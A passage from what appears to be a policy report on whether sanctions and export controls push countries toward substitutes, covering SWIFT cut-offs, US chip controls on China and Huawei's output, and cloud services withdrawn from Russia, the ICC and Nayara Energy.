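The dollar also lost more ground in industrial goods under sanctions and in goods with both civilian and military uses. Sellers of these goods had the most reason to fear secondary sanctions, and a payment that avoids American banks is harder for the United States to trace. But the study cannot isolate the effect of losing SWIFT, because governments also froze Russia's central bank reserves and restricted exports at about the same time. As an example of the cost of being cut off, it cites a bank that reportedly charged a 50% commission on incoming dollar transfers in autumn 2023.

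A smaller effect on companies outside Russia may matter more for the objection to cloud controls. Berthou (2023), in *International sanctions and the dollar*, examined French customs data from 2011 to 2020. Russia came under sanctions in 2014 but still had SWIFT throughout this period. Six years after the sanctions began, French exporters were about 4 percentage points less likely to invoice sales to Russia in dollars, and they had shown no such trend before 2014. The drop was larger among clients of a French banking group that the United States had punished in 2014 for dollar transactions with sanctioned countries. French exporters moved some business out of reach of American law even though France was not a target of the sanctions.

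These shifts were confined to trade with Russia. The dollar and currencies pegged to it probably made up close to 60% of export invoicing outside the United States and the euro area in the years up to 2023, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Beijing's Push to Grow the Renminbi's Use* (2026). The dollar accounted for 51% of payments on SWIFT in June 2026.

### Central banks' reserves

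Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts in a crisis. If sanctions were frightening countries away from the dollar in general, the effect would likely show up in these reserves. The dollar's share of them has fallen from over 70% in the late 1990s to a little under 60%, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to sanctions.

Gefang, Hall and Tavlas (2026), in *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves*, follow 53 countries from 1999 to 2023 and estimate all currencies' reserve shares together, so a rise in one share means a fall in others. In the version of their model that leaves out shocks common to all countries in a given year, US sanctions are associated with a 0.34 percentage point rise in the yuan's share and no significant change in the dollar's. EU sanctions are associated with a fall of about 3.6 percentage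 points in the euro's share.

Goldberg and Hannaoui find that countries under American financial sanctions tend to hold more of their reserves in dollars, other things being equal. Countries that vote against the United States at the United Nations also tend to hold more in dollars, but they tend to hold less once their reserves are large enough to cover their short-term foreign debts. A country with small reserves apparently cannot risk giving up the currency it is most likely to need. The pressure on the dollar's overall share between 2015 and 2020 came largely from a few holders, including China, India and Russia.

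Chinn, Frankel and Ito (2025), in *Reserves, Sanctions and Tariffs in a Time of Uncertainty*, conclude that American financial sanctions reduce dollar holdings. But when they analyse the dollar on its own, as a share of reserves that include gold, the effect is not statistically significant. The three studies give little support to the idea that countries in general are abandoning the dollar. They fit better with a move away from it by the few countries that both expect to be sanctioned and are able to leave.

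### What the cut-offs caused and what they achieved

Russia is the clearest case of outside pressure leading a country to build its own payment systems. It created both the card company and SPFS in the year of the first sanctions and the first threat to cut it off from SWIFT. American sanctions also led to the creation of INSTEX. CIPS is a mixed case, because China had commercial reasons to build it, but sanctions later brought it more business.

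The substitutes that worked well enough were those a government could impose at home. Russia could tell its own banks, shops and employers to use Mir without any foreigner's agreement. But a payment abroad needs a willing foreign bank, and that bank has its own dollar business to protect. SPFS and INSTEX never overcame this problem. CIPS has made the most progress because so many companies already want to trade with China, but it has had to rely on SWIFT for much of its messaging.

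Whether the controls failed depends on their purpose. Iran had no comparable substitute for SWIFT in 2012 and accepted limits on its nuclear programme three years later, but the loss of SWIFT was only one of many pressures. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) finds that sanctions on Iran were most intense during the international effort of 2011 and 2012, rather than after 2018, when the United States acted without Europe. That weakens any simple claim that the loss of SWIFT brought Iran to negotiate, but it suggests that a control works better when the states that could offer a way round it take part.

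The cut-off did not stop Russia's trade, and the early exemptions for energy payments show that Europe did not intend it to. Trade between Russia and China passed $240 billion in 2023, and China's exports to Russia were two-thirds higher than in 2021, according to bne IntelliNews. By February 2026 only 13.1% of payments in Russia's foreign trade were in the currencies of countries that Russia classes as unfriendly, according to TASS in *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026). Chupilkin and colleagues argue that switching currencies has made trade in sanctioned goods harder to monitor and restrict, but they also cite evidence that the measures were fairly effective at shutting the targeted banks out of the euro area's main payment system. The analysis site Re: Russia argues that the costs of the workarounds build up over time. The sanctions therefore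 kept much of their power over particular banks but lost a good deal of it over Russia's trade.

### Where a cloud resembles a payment network

A national cloud is more like Mir, Russia's domestic card payment system, than SPFS, its alternative to SWIFT, because it is useful even if no foreigners join. The government can also move its own ministries onto it, as Russia moved public wages onto Mir. A state that controls access to clouds would therefore be overconfident if it expected them to be as hard to replace as SWIFT.

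A national cloud depends more on its equipment suppliers than Mir does. A card network can run on the same modest computers for years, but a national cloud still needs chips from suppliers who may fear secondary sanctions, as the Turkish banks did. A foreign company that rents chips to a sanctioned laboratory would face the same risk if it also sold to American customers or bought American hardware.

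The timing of a cut-off may matter as much as the technology. Russia was ready when Visa and Mastercard left because milder measures in 2014 had given it eight years to prepare. A government that cuts off a few cloud customers today may give others the time and motive to prepare for a wider cut-off. But they would also need a supply of chips, and AI hardware goes through several generations in eight years.

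## Chip export controls and China's domestic chip industry

A country that stops using American clouds still needs AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones from China, and China has spent heavily on making its own. Blocking chip exports is different from closing cloud accounts, but China has more money and engineering talent to replace what it loses than almost any other country. If controls on AI drive users beyond their reach, there should be signs of it in China.

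### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses to sell Nvidia's leading AI chips to China, or the tools needed to make similar chips there. The Netherlands and Japan, which make many of these tools, adopted their own controls in 2023. The American rules have changed many times since.

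| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the limits |
| December 2024 | BIS adds more tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China |
| Summer 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 after all |
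| September 2025 | BIS extends its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of, then suspends the change within two months |
| January 2026 | BIS opens the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licenses for data centres in five other countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users |

Diplomacy as well as security has shaped US export controls. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the ownership rule because of trade talks with Beijing, and describes a wider shift towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy.

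Until January 2026, US officials refused applications to sell chips like the H200 to China by default. They now decide case by case for chips below set limits on arithmetic speed and memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer, and it may ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch.

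The rule also covers Chinese cloud services. The buyer must check its customers' identities and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Chinese companies' data centres outside China did not benefit from the change, so these companies could now find it easier to get an H200 in Beijing than in Malaysia.

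H200s for China first passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The tariff closely resembles the payment for access in Clayton and colleagues' model. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

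Congress may soon limit what officials can license. In July 2026, senators planned to add three bills to the annual defence bill for 2027, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act is meant to make smuggled chips easier to trace. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology.

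Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text of the defence bill nor passed it, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

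### Whether the controls started China's programme

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the best-known case that the controls backfired. In 2025 he called them a failure, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the controls. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Huawei wants customers to trust its chips.

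Epoch AI, which sells no such products, describes how the effect could work. The controls push more computing jobs onto Huawei's Ascend chips. Those jobs expose faults, which Huawei's engineers fix, and the better chips and software then attract more jobs. Chinese developers may also share more details of their models with Huawei than Western developers would with a supplier. But Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage.

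People who doubt that export controls caused China's push for domestic chips usually point out that Beijing wanted its own chips long before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, aimed for 70% domestic supply of core components and materials within ten years. Huawei had a line of AI chips by 2019. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* compares the present drive with the 2010s, when China kept Google out and domestic internet companies took its place.

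The programme began before the 2022 controls, so they did not start it, but earlier American pressure may have played a part. The United States nearly put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business in 2018 by cutting off its American parts. It blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

Spending also rose after 2022. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round and about 204 billion in its second, which began in 2019. A third round in May 2024 raised 344 billion, slightly more than the first two together. The controls may have frightened the Chinese government into spending more, or it may have put more money into a programme it thought was working.

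### Evidence that separates the two causes

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with those whose Chinese customers did not. The first group became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. Beijing's industrial policy affected both groups, so the difference between them probably comes from the controls.

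This finding supports the first step of the objection to cloud controls, since a narrow restriction damaged commercial ties well beyond its targets. But often the American seller, rather than a frightened Chinese buyer, ended the relationship, perhaps to avoid legal trouble. Because the study measures broken relationships, it also cannot show whether the Chinese customers then found or built equally good replacements.

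When the United States relaxed its controls in 2025, Chinese customers largely did not go back to Nvidia, which suggests that American refusals were not their only reason for buying Chinese chips. Beijing advised companies to avoid the H20 and another Nvidia chip, and by September Nvidia had shipped no H20s to China under its new licenses, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*. Huang said the next month that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

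Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion of H200s from Nvidia in 2026. But that November, Beijing was still blocking some Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, according to a New York Times report summarised in Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026).

Chinese companies seem to have wanted Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose them when they can get them. The resistance came from their government, as the work of Clayton and colleagues suggests it would. Their reasoning also implies that a barrier against foreign chips is better evidence of a response to coercion than a subsidy for Chinese ones. China began its subsidies in 2014 and advised against using Nvidia's chips in 2025, within months of the United States banning the H20 and then allowing it again.

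In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. This gave the Chinese government good reason to discourage purchases. But by 2025 Huawei could make chips that competed with the deliberately weakened H20, so ordinary protectionism could also explain the timing of China's opposition. The controls most likely sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway, and affected its willingness to turn down American chips more than its decision to fund Chinese ones.

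### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by converting each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Its median estimates for 2026 are as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in trillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
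| Memory speed of that chip, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The chips in the last three rows are Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does much less arithmetic, so their combined computing power is much less than a quarter of Nvidia's. Huawei compares better on jobs that depend mainly on moving data in and out of memory, as answering users' questions often does. For these jobs, the 950DT may offer as much speed per dollar as the B300.

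These figures are the chips' rated specifications, and actual performance also depends on software. Nvidia's software usually gets more out of its hardware than the software for Chinese chips does, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many more of them together. It has connected 384 in one high-speed system and planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, but moving data across such a large system can slow it down.

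Huawei also trails because of export controls on chipmaking tools. Without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce such machines until after 2030. Huawei made the processor pieces in its 2026 chips much smaller than those in its 2025 chips, probably because SMIC's process still produces many defects and a larger piece is more likely to contain one.

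Memory is an even tighter limit on Chinese chip production. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026 use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. The other half need HBM. About two-thirds of those, or 510,000 chips, depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the remaining 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

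Chinese memory output is growing fast from this low base. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be about 14 to 20 times its output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

US controls on finished chips give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while US and allied controls on tools and memory limit how many of those customers Huawei can serve. People who say the controls built up Huawei tend to focus on the added demand, and those who say the controls worked tend to focus on the limits on supply. Both effects are real, but the limits on supply have been stronger so far.

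### China's large data centres

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest for AI in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings and estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei would have had available to install when each building opened.

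The researchers estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range would be about 12%. They searched broadly for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap at this site will not close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site's capacity will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building with newer Ascend chips should open. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings. China has plenty of electricity for them, but it is unclear whether Huawei can fill them with chips.

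### Training a model and running it

Chinese chips are much closer to replacing Nvidia's for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek also ran its finished models mostly on Western hardware.

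That has since begun to change. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also published its code for running the model on them, which should make it easier for other companies to switch. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it, but DeepSeek was describing a service in daily use rather than a demonstration.

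The best evidence that China can also train large models on its own chips is a claim by Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* treats this as a failure of the controls, because they were meant to prevent China from training frontier models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* is more cautious and examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

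Even if Meituan is right, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computing went into the model or how good it is. If Meituan's chips were like the Ascend 910Cs at Horinger, 50,000 of them would equal about 38,000 H100s, or around 3% of Colossus 2. Such a run would show that Chinese chips can support large-scale training, which had been in doubt, but not that China has enough of them to match the largest American runs.

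Other Chinese developers have relied on Nvidia chips outside China. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was among the strongest Chinese models of 2026, got most of its Nvidia chips by renting them abroad, according to reporting that Parekh summarises.

### One set of controls, three purposes

American officials have wanted the chip controls to slow China's training of frontier models, limit its total compute, and keep it dependent on American technology. These goals require different policies. Selling H200s makes China more dependent but also gives it more compute, while banning them does the reverse. The controls have also achieved some of these goals better than others.

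China's best models are probably three to six months behind the best American ones, which is what DeepSeek's researchers estimated in internal discussions in October 2026, according to Parekh. That gap looks small after four years of controls, but Chinese-made chips explain little of that, because China's leading developers have trained mostly on Nvidia chips that they smuggled in, rented abroad or bought legally. They have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's researchers expected the gap to grow to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely.

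So where the controls failed to hold back training, the main reason was evasion rather than the switch to Chinese chips that the objection predicts. A government can respond to evasion with better enforcement, as the United States is now trying to do with its rule on data centres abroad, but it has fewer ways to respond to a good Chinese chip. Nobody knows how the models would compare if China had been able to buy as many chips as it liked, so the controls may have delayed Chinese developers by more than the present gap suggests.

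The controls have been most effective at limiting China's total compute. Chinese chips are good enough for many jobs, but Huawei cannot make nearly enough of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028.

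Actual sales were far lower. If Nvidia charged about $25,000 per chip, its $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter amounted to nearly 100,000 chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these sales added nearly half as much compute as Huawei makes in an average quarter. Rented chips weaken the limit further. Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign clouds in 2026, more than Huawei's entire output for the year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). An American rule could still cover those rented chips, unlike chips made in Chinese factories.

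The attempt to keep China dependent has gone worst. Beijing has told companies to avoid chips that the United States was willing to sell, and DeepSeek is now publishing software that makes it easier to leave Nvidia. These changes may last even if the United States drops its controls, since a company that has rewritten its software for Ascend chips has less reason to switch back. China still depends on foreign suppliers further up the supply chain, for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make many of these products, so the United States needs these allies' cooperation to restrict sales, which it did not need for Nvidia's chips.

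China's difficulty replacing Nvidia's chips is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States cut other countries off from American clouds. Huawei struggles to replace Nvidia because the United States and its allies also withhold the chipmaking tools and memory it needs. A country that lost access to American clouds but could still buy Nvidia's chips wouldn't have to make its own, so it could replace those clouds much faster than China is replacing Nvidia. However, the United States could later stop selling it chips.

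## Cloud services withdrawn from Russia, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

Russian companies lost access to American cloud services in stages between 2022 and 2024. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, left Microsoft after the United States imposed sanctions on the court's staff. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost its Microsoft services in July 2025 and regained them within days. These cases mostly involve email, documents and business software, which are easier to replace than the thousands of connected chips that an AI developer rents.

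### How American providers left Russia

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia, and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Most existing customers could stay. Bruegel's *Decoupling Russia*, written early in the war, notes that neither American nor EU sanctions explicitly covered software and online services, so companies were withdrawing mainly by choice. Financial sanctions had also made it hard for Russian customers to pay.

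In December 2023, the EU's twelfth package of sanctions prohibited companies from supplying enterprise or design software, including cloud versions, to companies registered in Russia, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies*. Microsoft wrote to customers that they would lose the affected products, and any data stored in them, after 20 March 2024. Amazon sent a similar letter, The Record reports. Microsoft reportedly postponed the date, then disconnected products in stages and did not cut off individual users, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024).

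All three reports rely heavily on Softline, a large Russian distributor of Microsoft products, which also sold Russian replacements and so had a reason to urge customers to switch. But the letters imply that some companies were still using Microsoft's cloud two years after the first warning. They may have found it hard to leave or not expected a full cut-off.

### What Russia could and could not replace

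Russia's effort to use its own software and data centres began before 2022. Since 2015 Russian law has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and since 2016 public bodies have had to favour Russian software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had never opened a cloud region in Russia, and domestic companies already led the market. In March 2022 President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by 2025. The withdrawal therefore sped up an existing policy, much as it did with the Mir payment card.

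Russia's cloud infrastructure market grew by roughly a third a year in 2023 and 2024. The largest suppliers include Yandex, an internet company; Rostelecom, a state-controlled telecoms company; and Cloud.ru, which began as part of the state bank Sberbank. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since cloud spending was rising quickly almost everywhere. But Russian businesses kept operating after Microsoft and Amazon closed their accounts, so the domestic clouds were evidently good enough for most office work and record keeping.

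Russian companies are much weaker in AI, because they still need foreign chips. Nvidia stopped shipping to Russia in 2022, so they now have to buy its chips through intermediaries, and they do not publish how many they buy. Yandex's largest publicly listed supercomputer, which dates from 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, with roughly the computing power of 500 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of an estimated 81,000 H100s. Yandex has probably added chips since 2021, but to match Horinger it would need more than a hundred times the computing power of that supercomputer.

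Neither Sberbank's GigaChat models nor Yandex's YandexGPT models are close to the leading American or Chinese models, partly because of this chip shortage and partly because many Russian AI researchers have left the country. To train YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, Yandex started from the published weights of a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The cloud ban probably did little to weaken Russia's economy on its own. Western governments also lost a source of information, because a court can no longer order an American provider to hand over the records of a company that now stores them with Cloud.ru. The chip controls have done more to hold back Russian AI, and they would have had most of that effect even if Amazon had kept its Russian customers for ordinary storage.

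### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the United States denies that the court has any authority over Americans or Israelis. By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned more than a dozen people under the order, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

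American companies may not serve anyone on the sanctions list. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, says in EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) that he booked a hotel in France through Expedia and lost the reservation 12 hours later. He compares his life under sanctions to living in the 1990s.

The first official on the list was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denies ever suspending services to the court, according to Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*. Both claims could be true if Khan lost his mailbox while the court kept its contract. Microsoft has referred to the disconnection of a sanctioned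 official, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court made that decision.

Who closed the account may not matter much to other customers, because either way an American order against one person had affected the email system of an organisation in the Netherlands.

### The court's move to German software

The court had been tying itself more closely to Microsoft until shortly before the sanctions. In February 2024 it invited bids for a telephone service compatible with Microsoft 365 and Teams (ICC, *Fixed Telephony and Voice over IP Services*, 2024). By December 2024 its member states were worried enough to let its contingency fund cover sanctions-related costs (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

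The International Criminal Court's decision to leave Microsoft became public on 30 October 2025, when the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported it, according to The Stack. Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025) reports that the court was then about to sign contracts for openDesk, a set of open-source programs for documents, email and other office work. The move covered about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Microsoft urged the court to reconsider, TechSpot reports.

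ZenDiS, a company owned by the German state, maintains openDesk. Germany founded ZenDiS in December 2022, more than two years before Trump's order, to make its public bodies less dependent on foreign software. American sanctions caused the court to switch to openDesk, and it could do so quickly because Germany had already paid to build the software for its own reasons.

The court's deputy prosecutor told the Financial Times that it had moved its office software to openDesk by September 2026, according to Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026). ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), based on the same interview, also reports that the court has stopped using Microsoft's software. A day earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported that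 Microsoft stopped working with the court because of American restrictions. The court's account, in which it left Microsoft, fits better with the contracts it was preparing a year before.

The court's known costs are small. Its draft budget for 2027 sets aside just over €1 million to keep its IT running, including the move to services outside American jurisdiction, and another €140,000 for advice on the migration, according to *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews that cites the state news agency TASS. The court can also draw on its €10 million contingency fund. Even if the whole million went on replacing software, it would come to less than €600 per workstation. The total is probably higher, since the 2027 budget excludes spending in 2025 and 2026 and, according to Middle East Eye, the court keeps most of its protective measures confidential.

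The court is still budgeting for migration in 2027, which suggests that it has not finished. A court also needs software for examining digital evidence and storage for large amounts of it, as IO+'s *Nieuwe Amerikaanse sancties ICC bedreigen Europese soevereiniteit* (2026) points out, and an office suite provides neither.

### Sanctions on the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States added the court itself to its sanctions list. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim was to cripple the court's ability to operate. But the same day the US Treasury issued four general licenses permitting dealings that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) lists one for telecommunications and enterprise software.

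American technology companies may therefore keep supplying software to the court. The license has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper's report. The US State Department told the newspaper that it often grants exemptions when they serve American economic interests and national security. By then the court had replacement office software, so a cutoff would have done it little harm but would have alarmed Microsoft's other European customers. That gave the United States good reason to hold back, as Clayton and colleagues' model would suggest.

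The court is in more danger from its banks. A separate license lets it keep operating for 180 days, until early April 2027. According to EenVandaag, companies that deal with the court after that risk very large fines, and ABN AMRO, the Dutch bank that pays its staff, may close the court's accounts. The court's registrar told the programme that one state was using global dependencies as chokeholds. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wants to move the court's account to a central bank, which would have less to fear from the US Treasury.

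European technology companies may also fear American sanctions. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, has refused new contracts with the court because of them, and that 28 companies have asked the Dutch government and parliament to protect the court's suppliers. Both claims come from one unnamed diplomat who spoke to TASS, and they need confirmation. They would fit the behaviour of the Turkish banks that dropped Russia's Mir card. EU law forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but IO+ notes that a European fine worries a bank less than losing access to dollars.

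By late November 2026, the sanctions had not made the court abandon its cases against Israelis, if that is their purpose. The court was also preparing to open the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. The new software and the Treasury's licenses both helped it keep working, but it will face a harder test when the 180 days run out.

### Nayara Energy's dispute with Microsoft

Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The company has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, WorldECR (2025) reports.

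Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to Rediff, an Indian internet firm, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained Microsoft was blocking access to Nayara's own data, even though its licenses were fully paid. Nayara also argued that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the sanctions, which were neither Indian nor American law.

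Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored them two days later, before the next hearing. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara withdrew its petition, but the judge left it free to return to court if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

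The refinery cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of email.

A similar dispute with SAP, a German company whose software many large businesses use to manage accounts and supplies, lasted much longer. SAP suspended technical support for Nayara in July 2025, according to Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026). In September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP to resume support, finding that the suspension appeared to breach its contract, Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports. A provider in this position may have to break either its home country's law or a court order in its customer's country.

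Nayara first used a stopgap and sued, then went back to Microsoft when it could. A customer with a sympathetic court at home may not need a substitute for long. Such courts also limit the control, because one state may order a provider to serve a customer that another state has ordered it to refuse.

### What changed in India

Indian officials turned to domestic software in the months that followed. In September 2025 the minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that he was moving to office software from Zoho, an Indian company. In October the education ministry told its officials to use it, and the home minister, Amit Shah, moved his email to Zoho. The government was also moving the email accounts of about 1.2 million employees to a service that Zoho runs.

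Nayara's cut-off explains little of the email project. Zoho won that contract in 2023, and its service replaced the government's own email system, not Microsoft's. The other announcements came soon after the United States had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had urged Indians to buy Indian products. Nayara's loss of email gave supporters of Indian software an example to cite, but the trade dispute probably influenced the government more.

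Zoho's own investment also began earlier. Business Today's *Zoho unveils India designed Nathu La server* (2026) reports that the company spent five years developing the server, so it must have started around 2021. Fear of sanctions is only one reason to want a second supplier. Hindustan Times' *Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw says Microsoft outage creates an ‘unexpected opportunity’* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after a technical failure at Microsoft, the founder of the drug company Biocon urged Indian businesses to consider domestic backups such as Zoho.

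Some customers may use Zoho mainly to bargain with other suppliers. Its founder, Sridhar Vembu, claims that Microsoft cut its price by 90% for a customer that was considering a move to Zoho, according to Business Today's *'They dropped the price by 90%'* (2026). Vembu did not name the customer or give the size of the contract, and his company stands to gain from the claim. If true, the claim would fit Clayton and colleagues' argument that a better alternative weakens a supplier's hold even over customers who stay.

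Microsoft has continued to expand in India. In August 2026 it opened its fourth Indian cloud region, a group of data centres in Hyderabad, and reported double-digit growth over two years for Azure, its cloud service, according to ANI's *Microsoft Hyderabad Cloud Region Boosts India AI Push* (2026). The Adani Group and HDFC Bank, two of India's largest companies, showed early interest. Azure might have grown faster without the dispute, but large Indian companies were not leaving it in great numbers a year later.

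### A whole economy and a single organisation

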